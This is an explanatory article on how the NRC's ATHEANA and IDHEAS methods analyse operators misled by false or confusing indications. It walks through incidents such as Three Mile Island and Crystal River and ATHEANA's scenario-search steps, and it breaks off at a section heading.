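# Misleading indications and wrong machine advice in human reliability analysis: ATHEANA and IDHEAS

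## What is a misleading indication, and what do ATHEANA and IDHEAS try to estimate?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a risk assessment that identifies how people can fail to take a needed action and estimates the probability of each failure. Regulators and plant owners use it alongside estimates of how often pumps, valves and power supplies break down. HRA works fairly well for errors such as skipping a step or running out of time. It is harder to analyze operators who act promptly and confidently on a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition, because their actions don't look like errors until the true condition is discovered.

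The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses and inspects American reactors, developed two methods that deal with this case. The main version of ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) dates from 2000. IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System) is a family of methods that the NRC published between 2017 and 2022.

### The control room and the risk model

A small crew runs a reactor from a control room, with operators at the panels and a supervisor who directs them. None of them can see the core or the water around it. Sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow and water level, the panels show the readings, and alarms sound when a reading crosses a set limit. The crew has to infer the state of the plant from these readings and alarms.

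When something goes wrong, the crew uses emergency operating procedures, which are written instructions for what readings to take and what to do depending on the results. Much of the safety equipment starts automatically. If the cooling system leaks, for example, pumps start and inject water. The crew can stop these pumps and eventually must, because too much water overfills the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure.

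A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of accident sequences that analysts use to calculate how often an accident such as core damage is expected to occur. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a small pipe leak, and branches wherever a safety function works or fails. A fault tree traces the failure of one of those functions, such as the injection of cooling water, back to smaller failures like a pump that does not start, a closed valve, or an operator who switches the pump off.

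In the model, an operator's switching off a needed pump is a human failure event (HFE), the loss of a component, system or function through human inaction or a wrong action. Its human error probability (HEP) is the chance of that failure given the circumstances. An HEP of 0.001 for stopping injection too early means that operators would do so in one of every thousand leaks of that kind. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its staff use to analyse incidents, gives typical values between 0.1 and 0.0001 for actions after an accident has begun.

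ATHEANA also describes events at a finer level, that of the unsafe action (UA). A UA is something people do, or fail to do, that leaves the plant less safe. In the main ATHEANA report, the NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000), the loss of high-pressure injection is an HFE, and operators turning off pumps A and B too early is a UA that leads to it. Several UAs can lead to the same HFE. The HFE also includes the crew's failure to notice and correct the mistake before the plant's condition changes, so a UA that someone reverses in time does not result in an HFE.

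An error of commission is a wrong action, such as turning off a needed pump, and an error of omission is a failure to take a needed action, such as starting a standby pump by hand. A performance-shaping factor (PSF) is a feature of the situation that changes the chance of either error, such as a procedure with its steps in the wrong order. The IDHEAS term is performance-influencing factor (PIF).

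An error-forcing context (EFC) is a combination of plant conditions and PSFs that makes a UA likely. An example would be a valve that has stuck open, combined with an indicator that shows it closed and a procedure that does not cover the situation. The NRC uses "forcing" to mean that the context makes a UA more likely, not certain. The ATHEANA team also tried to avoid the term "human error" because it believed circumstances had almost always set the operators up to fail.

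### Kinds of misleading indication

A misleading indication is a display, alarm or pattern of readings that supports a false belief about the plant, whether or not the instruments are working correctly. The incidents the NRC reviewed for ATHEANA include at least four kinds.

The most obvious misleading indication is a failed sensor that appears to work. A level gauge that freezes at its last reading shows a believable number while the tank empties. Something similar happened at the Prairie Island 2 reactor in February 1992, as workers lowered the water level during a shutdown. Unusually high nitrogen pressure had pushed one set of level instruments off the top of the scale. The workers had to correct the remaining readings for that pressure by hand. They made the correction wrongly, got a plausible but false level, and drained too much water.

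Some indicators can mislead operators even when they work as designed. A valve light may take its signal from the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position, so it changes to "closed" when the command goes out, even if the valve stays open. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island in 1979 worked this way. Position indicators also disagreed with the valves' actual positions at Dresden 2 in 1990 and at Crystal River 3 in 1991. The NRC attributes the Crystal River disagreement to both the design and an existing hardware fault.

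Crews can also miss the significance of an accurate reading because a larger or more ordinary disturbance seems to explain it. The Dresden crew was reducing power by about 100 megawatts an hour, a frequent night-shift job, when a relief valve stuck open. They could not tell the effects of the power reduction from those of the accident. At Oconee 3 in March 1991, water was draining from a shut-down reactor into a sump, and the crew attributed the sump's high-level alarm to washing work in the building.

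Correct readings can also mislead when they resemble a more familiar event. People who know a plant well diagnose largely by matching patterns, which is fast and usually right. They think most readily of events that are recent, frequent or superficially similar, and once they have an explanation they tend to look for evidence that confirms it. At Crystal River, the coolant pressure really was falling, but the crew thought the water was shrinking as it cooled, when the cause was a spray valve stuck open. Psychologists whose work went into ATHEANA call a scenario that opens with strong but wrong evidence a "garden path problem".

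A count of instrument failures will understate how often crews are misled, because crews can be misled even when every reading is true. A second sensor can expose a frozen gauge, and a switch on the valve itself fixes the misleading light, but no repair helps when the readings are already correct.

A false belief can also cause several actions in a row to fail. Two safety actions that each have an HEP of 0.01 will both fail with probability 0.0001 if the failures are independent. But if both actions depend on the same wrong diagnosis, the first failure makes the second nearly certain, and the joint probability is close to 0.01, a hundred times higher. In its 2025 handbook, the NRC lists misleading feedback, masked symptoms and disbelief of indications among the reasons to suspect this kind of dependence.

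### Displays and decision aids

The examples so far all concern displays, which show measurements such as pressure or valve position. A decision aid outputs a conclusion, such as "leak in steam generator B" or "start the second injection pump", and so does some of the interpretation that the crew would otherwise do.

The boundary is not sharp. An alarm compares a reading with a limit that an engineer chose. Some displays also show calculated values, such as the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point, which is computed from temperature and pressure with a fixed formula. But an operator who doubts that margin can look up the two inputs and redo the calculation.

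With a machine-learning aid, the operator has no such short calculation to repeat. Its developers gather a large set of examples, each pairing a record of plant readings with the right answer. Serious accidents are rare, so most of the accident examples have to come from simulators. In training, the program adjusts its internal numbers a little at a time until its answers match the right ones as often as possible. In use, it takes in live readings and outputs a diagnosis or a proposed action, often as a ranked list with a score for each entry. The score reflects how well the readings fit what the program learned from its examples. It does not measure anything in the plant, and it can be high for a condition that no example covered.

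A wrong recommendation is a diagnosis or proposed action from a decision aid that is incorrect for the actual state of the plant. It can occur even when every sensor is working properly. It can also result from a faulty sensor, in which case the crew sees a false reading and a false conclusion that appear to support each other. ATHEANA was developed before such aids were a practical concern in control rooms. In the 2000 report, the NRC notes in parentheses that digital systems may also have instrumentation problems that cause misunderstandings.

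### Why a nominal error rate was not enough

Most HRA methods before ATHEANA started from a nominal error rate, the chance that a trained person fails at a type of task under ordinary accident conditions, and then adjusted it. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC still uses, came out after ATHEANA but keeps this older build. An analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, takes the nominal HEP for each part, and multiplies it by factors for eight PSFs, among them available time, stress, training, procedures and the human-machine interface. When the result approaches or exceeds 1, a correction keeps it in range:

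HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here N is the nominal HEP and C is the product of the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and C = 200, multiplying them gives 2, which cannot be a probability, while the formula gives 0.67.

The arithmetic can produce a high error probability for a crew with a misleading display, but it gives analysts no way to find that situation. An analyst can raise the multiplier for the human-machine interface only after recognising that some display will mislead the crew in this sequence, and the usual practice did not help analysts recognise this. According to the NRC, they rated PSFs for the nominal version of an accident. A panel layout can be adequate for that version but a serious handicap in a variant where one obscure valve light becomes the most important indication in the control room.

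PRA practice widened the gap. PRA models group many different accidents into one class and treat equipment as either working or failed, which leaves out the partial failures that produce confusing symptoms. Analysts often assumed the "most challenging" version of an initiating event, by which they meant the hardest on the equipment, with the most pumps needed in the shortest time. A slower leak with ambiguous readings may be much harder for the operators, even if it demands less of the pumps. When analysts did include instrument faults, they mostly considered whether automatic equipment would fail to start, and hardly considered what the operators would believe.

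Operating experience suggested to the developers that the omission was large. An NRC office counted 14 events in 41 months, up to 1995, in which a safety feature was wrongly bypassed or defeated. An earlier NRC review looked at 11 events in which human actions had played a significant part. Unusual plant conditions, together with procedures that did not fit them, strongly influenced eight of these events, and six of the 11 involved errors of commission. Simulator instructors told the ATHEANA team that they could make crews fail by combining the right plant conditions with the right expectations. This evidence can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the 11 events were all ones in which human actions mattered, and nobody counted the times a crew coped with confusing plant conditions. It does show that the failures that stood out in the incident record were not the ones in the models,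 which were mostly omitted procedure steps.

ATHEANA analysts therefore begin with the context. They estimate how often a situation arises in which error is very likely, and then how likely the error is in that situation. In an invented example, crews wrongly stop injection in one leak out of a thousand when the indications are clear, but one leak in a hundred has indications that mislead half of all crews into stopping it. Leaks with clear indications then contribute about 0.001 to the HEP, and leaks with misleading ones contribute about 0.005. About five in six failures come from 1% of the leaks, and an analyst who studies only the typical leak will miss them.

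IDHEAS-ECA, the IDHEAS method that NRC staff now apply to incidents, also estimates an HEP for a given context. The analyst describes the scenario and then selects the factors that apply, such as misleading information, and the method supplies the numbers.

### From ATHEANA to IDHEAS-ECA

Doubts about how PRA treats human behavior are older than either method. In 1978, six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a review group under Harold Lewis examined the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants and listed uncertainty about how people behave during an accident as one of its limitations.

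The NRC issued ATHEANA as a draft for comment in May 1998, put it through a peer review and a first trial, and published Revision 1 in May 2000. The NRC conceded in the foreword that scenario screening and quantification still needed work, and that results had to become more repeatable. *ATHEANA User's Guide* (Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, June 2007) describes the qualitative and quantitative analysis for practitioners.

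In November 2006, the Commission directed its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to work with the staff on the competing human reliability models and propose either a single model or guidance on which model to use in which circumstances (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021, *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*). The NRC (2021) told a conference on risk assessment that the staff chose the single model, and IDHEAS is the result.

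IDHEAS At-Power came out in 2017 and covers accidents that begin inside a plant while it is producing power. The NRC wanted it partly to reduce the differences between analysts who study the same event. The general methodology it draws on, IDHEAS-G, came out only later, in May 2021. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* dates from October 2022, after an earlier version in 2020. It extends to shutdown, external events and the use of portable emergency equipment.

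As of 2026, the NRC still has not settled on one method for its everyday work. Under the December 2025 revision of the NRC handbook, staff can use either SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA to quantify human actions in incident assessments. The handbook has no section on ATHEANA. Many of the HEPs in use come from neither method. The NRC keeps a PRA model of each plant, and the HEPs in those models are industry averages, written in SPAR-H format but not derived with SPAR-H.

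IDHEAS-ECA is becoming more widely used. In a January 2025 memorandum on *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, Brian Smith, a director in the NRC's research office, reported that a staff working group had used it to re-evaluate several of the most risk-significant HFEs in the plant models. The group also recommended improvements to the method and its guidance. On a web page last reviewed in August 2026, the NRC describes IDHEAS-ECA as a useful method for supporting its decisions.

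## How have competent operators come to act on a wrong picture of the plant?

### Three Mile Island 2

The accident at Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania is the only one to have badly damaged the core of an American commercial power reactor. It began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. This account mostly follows *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, the NRC's analysis of six incidents in an appendix to the main ATHEANA report.

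Workers had spent about 11 hours trying to clear a blocked pipe in the equipment that purifies the plant's feedwater, the water that takes heat from the reactor and turns to steam. They were using air from the supply that also operates the plant's valves. Moisture got into that supply, valves closed, and the feedwater stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and the reactor shut down automatically. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but the valves in their lines were shut, probably because someone had left them that way after maintenance 42 hours earlier. Tags on the control panel covered the indicators that would have shown the valves were shut. The crew discovered the problem after eight minutes and opened the valves.

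The rising pressure had also opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer. The valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The panel light showed the valve as closed because it indicated the command sent to the valve rather than its position. The pipe downstream was hot, as it would be with the valve open, but this valve had a history of leaking, so the crew was used to a hot pipe.

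The water level misled them too. In an ordinary small leak, the level in the pressurizer falls. Here the opening was at the top, so water moved up toward it, and the level rose while the system was losing water. The gauge showed 363 inches and was still rising, and the procedures set a limit of 400. The operators believed that the system was about to "go solid", which means fill with water and lose the steam cushion that keeps pressure under control. They had come from the Navy's nuclear program, where going solid is a major worry. The plant's training had not changed their view of it and had not covered leaks through the relief valve. The emergency injection pumps had started automatically, but about five minutes into the accident the operators cut the flow almost to zero.

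Over the next hour and a half, a series of readings did not fit the crew's belief. The NRC gives these times and responses:

| Time | Reading | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|
| 04:14 to 04:20 | The tank that collects the relief valve's discharge burst its safety disk and lost pressure | Noticed the drop but did not connect it with an open valve |
| From 04:25 | The relief valve's discharge pipe was hot | Twice put this down to heat left over from the valve's first opening |
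| 04:38 | Pumps were running in the sump of the containment building | Turned the pumps off |
| After 04:40 | Boron in the coolant was low and the neutron count was rising, signs that the core was drying out | Did not understand the significance |
| 05:00 | The containment building was at 170°F and above normal pressure | Apparently did not notice |
| 05:14 and 05:41 | The main coolant pumps were vibrating, because steam was mixing with the water | Shut the pumps down, first in one loop and then in the other |

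Temperature sensors above the core read so high that the crew concluded the sensors were faulty. Some of the most useful instruments were on panels the operators could not see from their normal positions. The NRC reports that the computer printout of plant readings was running more than two hours late. It credits people who arrived at a shift change with discovering the open relief valve.

At 06:22 the operators closed a second valve in the same line, and the leak stopped. They did not restore the injection until 07:20, according to the NRC's detailed log, or 08:17, according to its summary. The crew had wrongly believed that the first valve was closed and that the system had too much water in it, and they still held the second belief after correcting the first. At its lowest, the water stood about three feet above the bottom of the core, and fuel temperatures passed 2,500°F.

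### Crystal River, Dresden and Fort Calhoun

After Three Mile Island, American plants adopted new training, equipment and emergency procedures, but similar mistakes continued. The new procedures direct crews to respond to symptoms such as low pressure without first having to identify the cause.

Crystal River 3 in Florida was starting up early on December 8, 1991, when the coolant pressure rose slightly. A valve opened to spray water into the pressurizer, which lowers the pressure by condensing steam. The valve's actuator then failed and left the valve partly open, but the indicator light showed it closed. The crew believed the pressure was falling because the coolant was shrinking as it cooled, so they raised reactor power several times to warm it. They also shut off a steam flow they suspected of causing the cooling, but this made no difference. An operator worked the spray valve's switch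 to make sure the valve was closed. Because the actuator was broken, the valve stayed partly open and the pressure kept falling, which the crew took as further evidence that the valve was not the cause.

The reactor shut down on low pressure at 03:09. Two minutes later, as the pressure neared the point at which emergency injection starts automatically, an operator blocked it from starting. He had not asked a supervisor, and nobody knew why the pressure was dropping. At 03:19 supervisors had the block removed, and injection began. The crew soon stopped it for fear of overfilling the pressurizer, and the pressure fell again. At 03:53 a supervisor suggested that closing another valve in the spray line might help. Within a minute the pressure was rising rapidly, just over an hour after the original fault.

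In August 1990, the crew at Dresden 2 in Illinois faced the same kind of misleading indicator light as the crew at Three Mile Island. The light showed a stuck-open relief valve as closed, and the reactor's pressure was too low to have opened it. However, the discharge pipe was at 310°F, and an acoustic monitor on a back panel indicated that the valve was open. About a minute after the back-panel alarm, an engineer correctly concluded that it was.

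The Dresden crew made their more serious mistake after diagnosing the problem correctly. Steam from the valve was heating the pool of water that condenses it, and the engineer in charge of the shift overreacted to the pool's rising temperature by opening other valves to send steam elsewhere, which cooled the reactor too fast. In training, a stuck relief valve had usually been the start of a much worse accident, in which the reactor also fails to shut down. The procedures gave no guidance on controlling pressure in the simpler case.

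On July 3, 1992, an electrical fault at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska led to a leak through a stuck valve on the pressurizer, and the crew could not isolate it. The computer displays they normally used for containment temperature and the coolant's margin to boiling were malfunctioning. The crew also had to deal with false fire alarms, toxic gas alarms and a burst gauge.

The Fort Calhoun procedures were also defective. A recent revision contained a wrong instruction about restarting the main coolant pumps, which the operators knew enough not to follow. Following another instruction, they shut off the relief valves that protect the system from excess pressure, but they later recognized the problem and reopened the line. The crew mostly coped, using their own knowledge to correct the procedures. The NRC uses Fort Calhoun to illustrate how poor displays can leave a crew with a wrong understanding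 of the plant, but it does not identify a specific false belief.

### Where each response failed

The psychological model behind ATHEANA divides a crew's response into four stages: detection (noticing a reading), situation assessment (working out what it means), response planning (deciding what to do), and response implementation (doing it). The crew's situation model is its current explanation of what the plant is doing.

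Complete failures of detection are uncommon while a reactor is at power, because there are so many alarms. The NRC compared five incidents and found such a failure only in the overdraining at Prairie Island, which happened during a shutdown.

The main failure at Three Mile Island was in situation assessment. Cutting the injection would have been sensible if the system had held too much water. Crystal River began with the same kind of failure, but the crew also planned badly, blocking a safety system without knowing what was wrong. They then made an implementation error by leaving the emergency procedure as soon as its conditions for stopping injection were met, so they never reached a later step for closing the spray line.

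The excessive cooling at Dresden was mainly a failure of planning. Implementation also contributed, because the order to open the extra valves did not specify how many to open or at what pressure to close them. At Fort Calhoun, the faulty procedures affected planning, and the control room's layout made implementation harder. The controls for the injection valves were 8 to 10 feet from the gauges that showed their effect, so the job needed two people.

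A crew can also form a wrong picture from a conversation. After an automatic shutdown at North Anna 2 in Virginia in April 1993, an operator asked permission to "secure" the emergency feedwater system. His supervisors thought he meant to reduce its flow, but he turned the whole system off while the signal to run it was still present. The switches and alarms showed the true state, but nobody noticed for 18 minutes, until the crew reached a procedure step about returning the system to normal. The main feedwater was working by then, so the reactor never lost its cooling.

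### How a wrong belief survives contrary evidence

A control room has far more readings than anyone can follow, so operators have to decide quickly which ones deserve attention. According to the NRC, an operator who sees a reading is likely to check whether it fits the current explanation, whether it could be false, and whether it is normal for what the plant is doing. A "yes" to any of these usually ends the inquiry. This saves a great deal of effort when the explanation is right, but when it is wrong, the same checks lead operators to dismiss evidence against it.

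Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing explanation, was strong at Crystal River. The crew believed the coolant was getting colder, and both the falling pressure and plant workers' reports of steam flow fitted that explanation. Cooling should also have shrunk the coolant and lowered the pressurizer level, but the crew did not reconsider when the level was steady or rising.

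A fixation error is a failure to revise an explanation as new evidence comes in, as happened during the hours without injection at Three Mile Island. Heavy workload makes fixation more likely, because people who are short of time tend to stop analyzing once they have an explanation that roughly fits, and then interpret later readings in light of it. Each of the readings in the table above had some innocent explanation or was easy to miss, and the crew never connected them.

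Operators may also dismiss an odd reading as an instrument error. They tend to do this when the instrument has given false readings before, when they can think of a cause for a false reading, or when the reading conflicts with what they already believe. The first two are reasonable grounds for doubt, but the third is circular because the operators are using their belief to reject evidence against it. The crew at Three Mile Island had the first kind of reason to discount the hot pipe, since the valve was known to leak, but much less reason to discount the core temperatures. At Oconee 3, the crew suspected the level transmitter when the level really was falling.

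The Crystal River crew made the opposite mistake by believing the spray valve light, even though they had heard in a briefing at the start of the shift that it was giving trouble. Telling crews to be more skeptical of their instruments would have helped there, but it would have made things worse at Three Mile Island and Oconee, where the crews rejected correct readings.

### What made the wrong action look right

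The ATHEANA team concluded that the important mistakes in these incidents happened when an unusual plant condition exposed a weakness in the training, procedures or displays that had done little harm until then, and were not random lapses. The light at Three Mile Island was accurate as long as the valve responded to its commands, and the fear of going solid was reasonable when the system really was filling up. When the relief valve stuck open, the light gave a false indication and the rising level became misleading. The operators' training then gave them a strong reason to cut the injection, and the procedures gave no direct guidance on that kind of leak.

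The team called this combination an error-forcing context. The NRC often describes it as a mismatch between how the plant is behaving and what the crew has learned to expect.

The idea also changes what counts as a remedy. Disciplining the operator who blocked injection at Crystal River would have left the next crew with the same light and the same gap in the procedures. Plant managers there considered a new procedure for diagnosing a loss of pressure control, clearer rules on overriding safety systems, and more training on such events.

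### The problem of hindsight

An analyst who studies an incident already knows how it ended. Someone who knows that the relief valve was open can pick out the few relevant signals from many alarms, and can treat almost anything unfavorable in the control room as a cause. This can make the context look more compelling than it was for the people working in it.

The NRC's choice of cases adds to the problem. It selected the Prairie Island and Oconee cases partly because it already knew that many factors had hurt performance in them. It selected the Crystal River, Dresden and Fort Calhoun cases mainly because they resembled a small leak of coolant. If a hundred crews met a light that showed the wrong valve position, and 99 of them realized it at once, the remaining crew would still be the most likely to become a case study.

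Some of the influences in these analyses are also weak on their own. The NRC lists the time, between 3 and 4 a.m., as a negative influence on the crew at Crystal River, but crews on most night shifts do not block emergency injection. Its summaries use a standard list of seven features: extreme conditions, existing faults, misleading information, ignored information, multiple hardware failures, a change of plant state in progress, and resemblance to another event. Three Mile Island had six from the start, Crystal River had five, and North Anna had two. These totals are hard to interpret without a similar count for shifts when nothing went wrong.

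Dresden's crew had a false valve light and recognized that it was wrong. Fort Calhoun's crew had failed displays and bad procedures but made few serious mistakes. So neither a misleading light nor a defective procedure is enough on its own to make a crew fail. This fits the view that combinations of conditions matter but doesn't prove it, since an analyst can nearly always find some combination after the fact.

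Simulator studies are less prone to hindsight bias because the researchers set the conditions in advance. According to the NRC, 70% of the crews' errors and near misses in one program sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, involved information processing or diagnosis and decision-making. That supports ATHEANA's emphasis on how crews understand the plant, but it does not show how often a particular context leads to a mistake.

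### The dispute over "error-forcing context"

*NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"* (December 1999), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on a late draft of ATHEANA, praised the move away from "human error" and toward the context in which operators act. But the committee found that the draft used "error-forcing context" inconsistently and that the term was sometimes misleading, and it wanted a more descriptive one. The draft defined the term as a situation in which error is likely, yet a later chapter allowed for a context "so noncompelling that there is no increased likelihood" of the unsafe action.

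The objection affects the analysis as well as the wording. If an error-forcing context makes error likely by definition, an analyst who uses the label has already assumed part of the answer. Incident studies encourage this assumption because the crew in the incident did make the error. If a context's effect can range from nothing to near certainty, the analyst can't infer the probability of error from the label and has to estimate it case by case.

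The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also wanted the analysis of context to include safety culture, because operators sometimes have to weigh safety against keeping the plant running. In April 1994, for example, river grass was clogging the cooling water intake at Salem 1 in New Jersey, and the crew cut power by as much as 8% a minute to try to avoid a shutdown. The NRC found that the crew had no guidance on when to give up and believed management expected extraordinary efforts to keep going.

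The NRC in effect replied by keeping the term "error-forcing context". The final report of May 2000 still defines it as a context in which error is likely. The wording still varies, since the executive summary has "very likely" and another passage describes contexts that virtually force operators to fail. The NRC concedes some weaknesses in the foreword, but the name is not among them. In practice, analysts can still give a weak context a low probability of error, because they estimate that probability separately from how often the context arises.

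## How does ATHEANA search for contexts that lead operators into error?

A prospective analysis looks at accidents that have not happened, so analysts have no known mistake to work back from. There are also too many combinations of faults, readings and procedure steps to check them all. ATHEANA narrows the search by assuming that operators act logically on their understanding of the plant, a premise Bley, Cooper and colleagues set out in *Philosophy of ATHEANA*. Analysts therefore look for conditions in which a harmful action would seem sensible to a trained crew. Bley and colleagues argue that without a theory of how people are misled, analysts could only look for repeats of earlier incidents.

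The NRC's main report of 2000 sets out ten steps. The first eight make up the search, and the last two produce the probabilities and put them into the PRA. The report recommends a team led by an HRA analyst, with a PRA analyst, a simulator trainer, a senior reactor operator and a specialist in how heat and water move through the plant.

### Setting up the analysis

In step 1, the team defines the issue. Requests for an analysis are often vague, so the team agrees on a precise question with the requester and expresses it in terms of the PRA. In an invented example, the managers of a plant like Three Mile Island want to know whether their crews might mishandle a small coolant leak. The team narrows this to asking what conditions would lead a crew to stop emergency injection while the reactor still needs it.

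In Step 2 the team chooses which initiating events to study. The NRC gives priority to events that leave little time, are unfamiliar, or split up the control room crew. It also includes fairly frequent events, because these shape what operators expect. A small leak qualifies because it is fairly frequent and because losing a single function, injection, can lead to core damage.

In step 3, the team describes the base case, which is the accident as operators expect it to unfold. Ideally, the team combines the plant operators' shared picture of the accident with an engineering calculation of how temperatures, pressures and levels would change. By 2000, American reactors shut down unexpectedly so rarely that most operators licensed in the previous five years had never been through even a common type of shutdown. Their shared picture came mainly from the simulator. The official safety calculations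 need adjusting because they leave out ordinary control equipment that would normally be running.

In the example's base case, the pressurizer's level and pressure fall together within minutes. The reactor shuts down, injection starts automatically and the level recovers. The crew stops the injection pumps when the procedure allows it.

In Step 4 the team defines the human failure events and unsafe actions. For each safety function, analysts ask whether the accident requires it, what equipment provides it and how that equipment can fail. They then ask what people could do that would have the same effect as an equipment failure. This picks up errors of commission, such as switching off a pump that is needed.

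The HFE in the example is that operators inappropriately stop high-pressure injection. They could do this by switching the pumps off, locking them out so they cannot restart automatically, or setting valves to divert the water. The rest of the example concerns switching the pumps off.

### Weak points in expectations and procedures

In Step 5, analysts look for weaknesses in what operators know and expect. Frequent training on one version of an event can make a crew slow to notice that a real event is different. In a rare event, the crew may have little relevant knowledge and no procedure that fits.

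The team also lists the crew's habitual responses and informal rules. At a reactor of this type, operators add water when the pressurizer level is low and reduce or stop injection when it is high or rising. The NRC's examples of informal rules include "Believe your indications", which comes from training, and the rule that some indications always give false readings, which comes from experience. These two rules conflict, so the team has to find out which one a crew would apply to a particular gauge.

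The team draws the written procedures as a flowchart and marks each branch to another procedure and each step that stops or rearranges equipment. In the example, the crew may stop injection when the coolant is well below its boiling point, the pressure is stable or rising, and the pressurizer level is above a minimum. The team marks this step as a possible trap because a false reading could make a condition appear to be met when it is not.

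### Searching for deviations

According to the NRC, no serious accident on record has followed the expected scenario. Step 6 is therefore a search for plausible departures from the base case. Forester, Bley and colleagues, in *A Description of the Revised ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis)*, describe four searches for the kind of mismatch seen in past incidents:

- The team applies guide words such as "less", "late", "too slow" and "repeated" to the base case. The technique comes from hazard studies in the chemical industry.
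- It checks whether a deviation could send the crew the wrong way at a decision point in the procedures or informal rules.
- It looks for failures in support systems, such as compressed air or cooling water, that could both start the accident and disable equipment needed to deal with it.
- It works backward from an unsafe action to the conditions that would prompt it.

The searches overlap on purpose, so that one may find a context that another misses. In the example, "less" and "too slow" suggest a smaller leak that drains the system over an hour or more. The team also works backward from the decision to stop injection and notes that a crew would be more willing to stop it if the level looked adequate.

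A slow leak alone would not deceive most crews, because the level gauge would show the loss of water. The team still keeps the scenario, because the NRC allows for cases in which a further fault, such as a failed indicator, could make a weak context strong. But each added fault makes the scenario rarer, and a very misleading combination may be too improbable to matter.

### The questions about false indications

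Analysts use two linked tables to connect a deviation with a human mistake. The first contains questions about whether readings change too little, too fast, too late or in an unexpected direction, and whether they are false. A "yes" leads to an entry in the second table, which lists error mechanisms, the types of error they could cause, and PSFs that would contribute. Error mechanisms are mental habits or limits that usually do no harm but can cause a mistake in the wrong circumstances.

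Both tables cover detection, situation assessment and response planning. They leave out response implementation, where the NRC assumes that the behavior of readings has a negligible effect. The entries for "one or more false indications" are, in shortened form:

| Stage | Questions | Error mechanisms | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Do the true and false readings together resemble an expected situation, so that the crew pays them little attention? | The overall pattern looks normal or harmless; the crew becomes complacent or stops monitoring other important readings | Training that instruments are very reliable; a habit of watching only a few sources; other indicators that are hard to see |
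| Situation assessment | Could other work in the plant seem to explain the readings? Will they leave the crew seriously uncertain? | The readings match the wrong remembered pattern or lead to the wrong procedure step; complacency; oversimplifying; eagerness to respond | The same training about instruments; repeated practice on a similar event; too much work, or too little apparent urgency, to look for verification |
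| Response planning | Do the readings make a needed action seem unnecessary or impossible? Do they call for contradictory actions? | Searching for one explanation of several changes; oversimplifying; giving too much weight to what is conspicuous, came first or comes easily to mind | Little training in unexpected conditions and problem solving; no other display to confirm the reading |

Training operators to trust their instruments is not a mistake in itself, and the NRC notes that normal practice requires crews to validate critical readings. The team therefore needs to find out whether crews do this under pressure and whether they have another display to check against.

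These questions fit a little awkwardly into the process. Step 6 is meant to cover real changes in the plant and Step 7 failed indicators, but analysts first use the tables in Step 6. In Step 7 they return to the second table mainly to find PSFs for mechanisms they have already identified. A team following the steps too literally could skip the questions about false indications. The NRC reduces this risk by encouraging analysts to think ahead and write down ideas for later steps.

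### Adding the stuck gauge

In step 7, the team adds complicating factors. The NRC lists several ways a level indicator can mislead, including a leak from the sensor, an uncorrected temperature effect and a sensor cut off from the system it measures. The team chooses the last and supposes that, after maintenance, a technician left a small valve closed between the pressurizer and the level sensor. The trapped pressure holds the main gauge at its normal reading of 55%. Nobody notices, because the actual level hardly moves while the reactor runs at steady power.

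The team's senior operator then points out that the same sensor controls the pump that normally tops up the coolant. The true level falls when the leak starts, but the controller still receives a signal of 55% and adds no extra water. The crew sees a normal level and a normal top-up flow, which seem to confirm each other although both depend on the same sensor.

As water leaves the pressurizer, the steam above it expands and the pressure slowly drops. The crew suspects a faulty heater or a leaking spray valve, since either would lower the pressure without draining the system. Eventually the reactor shuts down on low pressure and injection starts. The added water raises the pressure and keeps the coolant well below boiling. The gauge still reads 55%, although the true level is 10%, so all three conditions for stopping injection appear to hold. An operator switches off the pumps while the leak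 continues.

The questions about false indications can now be answered. For detection, the steady level and normal top-up flow look like ordinary operation. For situation assessment, the falling pressure has a believable explanation other than a leak. For response planning, the false level makes further injection seem unnecessary. Because the readings do not call for contradictory actions, nothing prompts the crew to stop and think, which makes the situation more dangerous.

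Questions elsewhere in the tables also apply to the scenario. The pressure changes more slowly than in the base case, and the level does not fall with the pressure as it should.

The team adds two PSFs, the crew's training that instruments are reliable and the location of the only other level gauge on a back panel. It leaves out fatigue and general stress because nothing in the scenario depends on them. The NRC warns analysts against adding too many such factors, since they can make the context less probable without making the mistake much more likely.

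### Could the crew recover?

In Step 8 the team asks whether the crew would discover the mistake in time. It identifies the corrective action, the time available, any new cues, and any extra people who might help. It then judges whether the cues are strong enough to overcome the original misunderstanding.

The corrective action in the example is easy, because the crew only has to restart the pumps. A slow leak also leaves plenty of time. The NRC treats time as the overriding factor when there is little of it, but a long interval does not guarantee recovery, as the crew at Three Mile Island showed. Several readings could reveal the fault:

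| Reading | What it shows | Why the crew might dismiss or miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge on the back panel | About 10% | Someone has to go and look, and might think this is the faulty gauge |
| Main level gauge | Still 55% after the shutdown, although the coolant has cooled and shrunk | The injected water could have made up the difference |
| Coolant pressure | Falls again after the pumps stop | It fits the suspected heater or spray fault |
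| Water in the containment building's sump | Rising | The crew may know of some minor seepage |
| Coolant's margin to boiling | Shrinking | It is hard to dismiss but appears late |

The back-panel gauge is the best check because it measures the same level with a separate sensor. The top-up flow would be useless as a check. If the procedure told crews to compare the two gauges before stopping injection, and the team was sure they would, the analysis of this scenario could end here. Without that instruction, the team keeps the scenario for quantification. It can also recommend adding the comparison to the procedure, or moving the gauge to a better position, before the probability is estimated.

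### How much depends on the team

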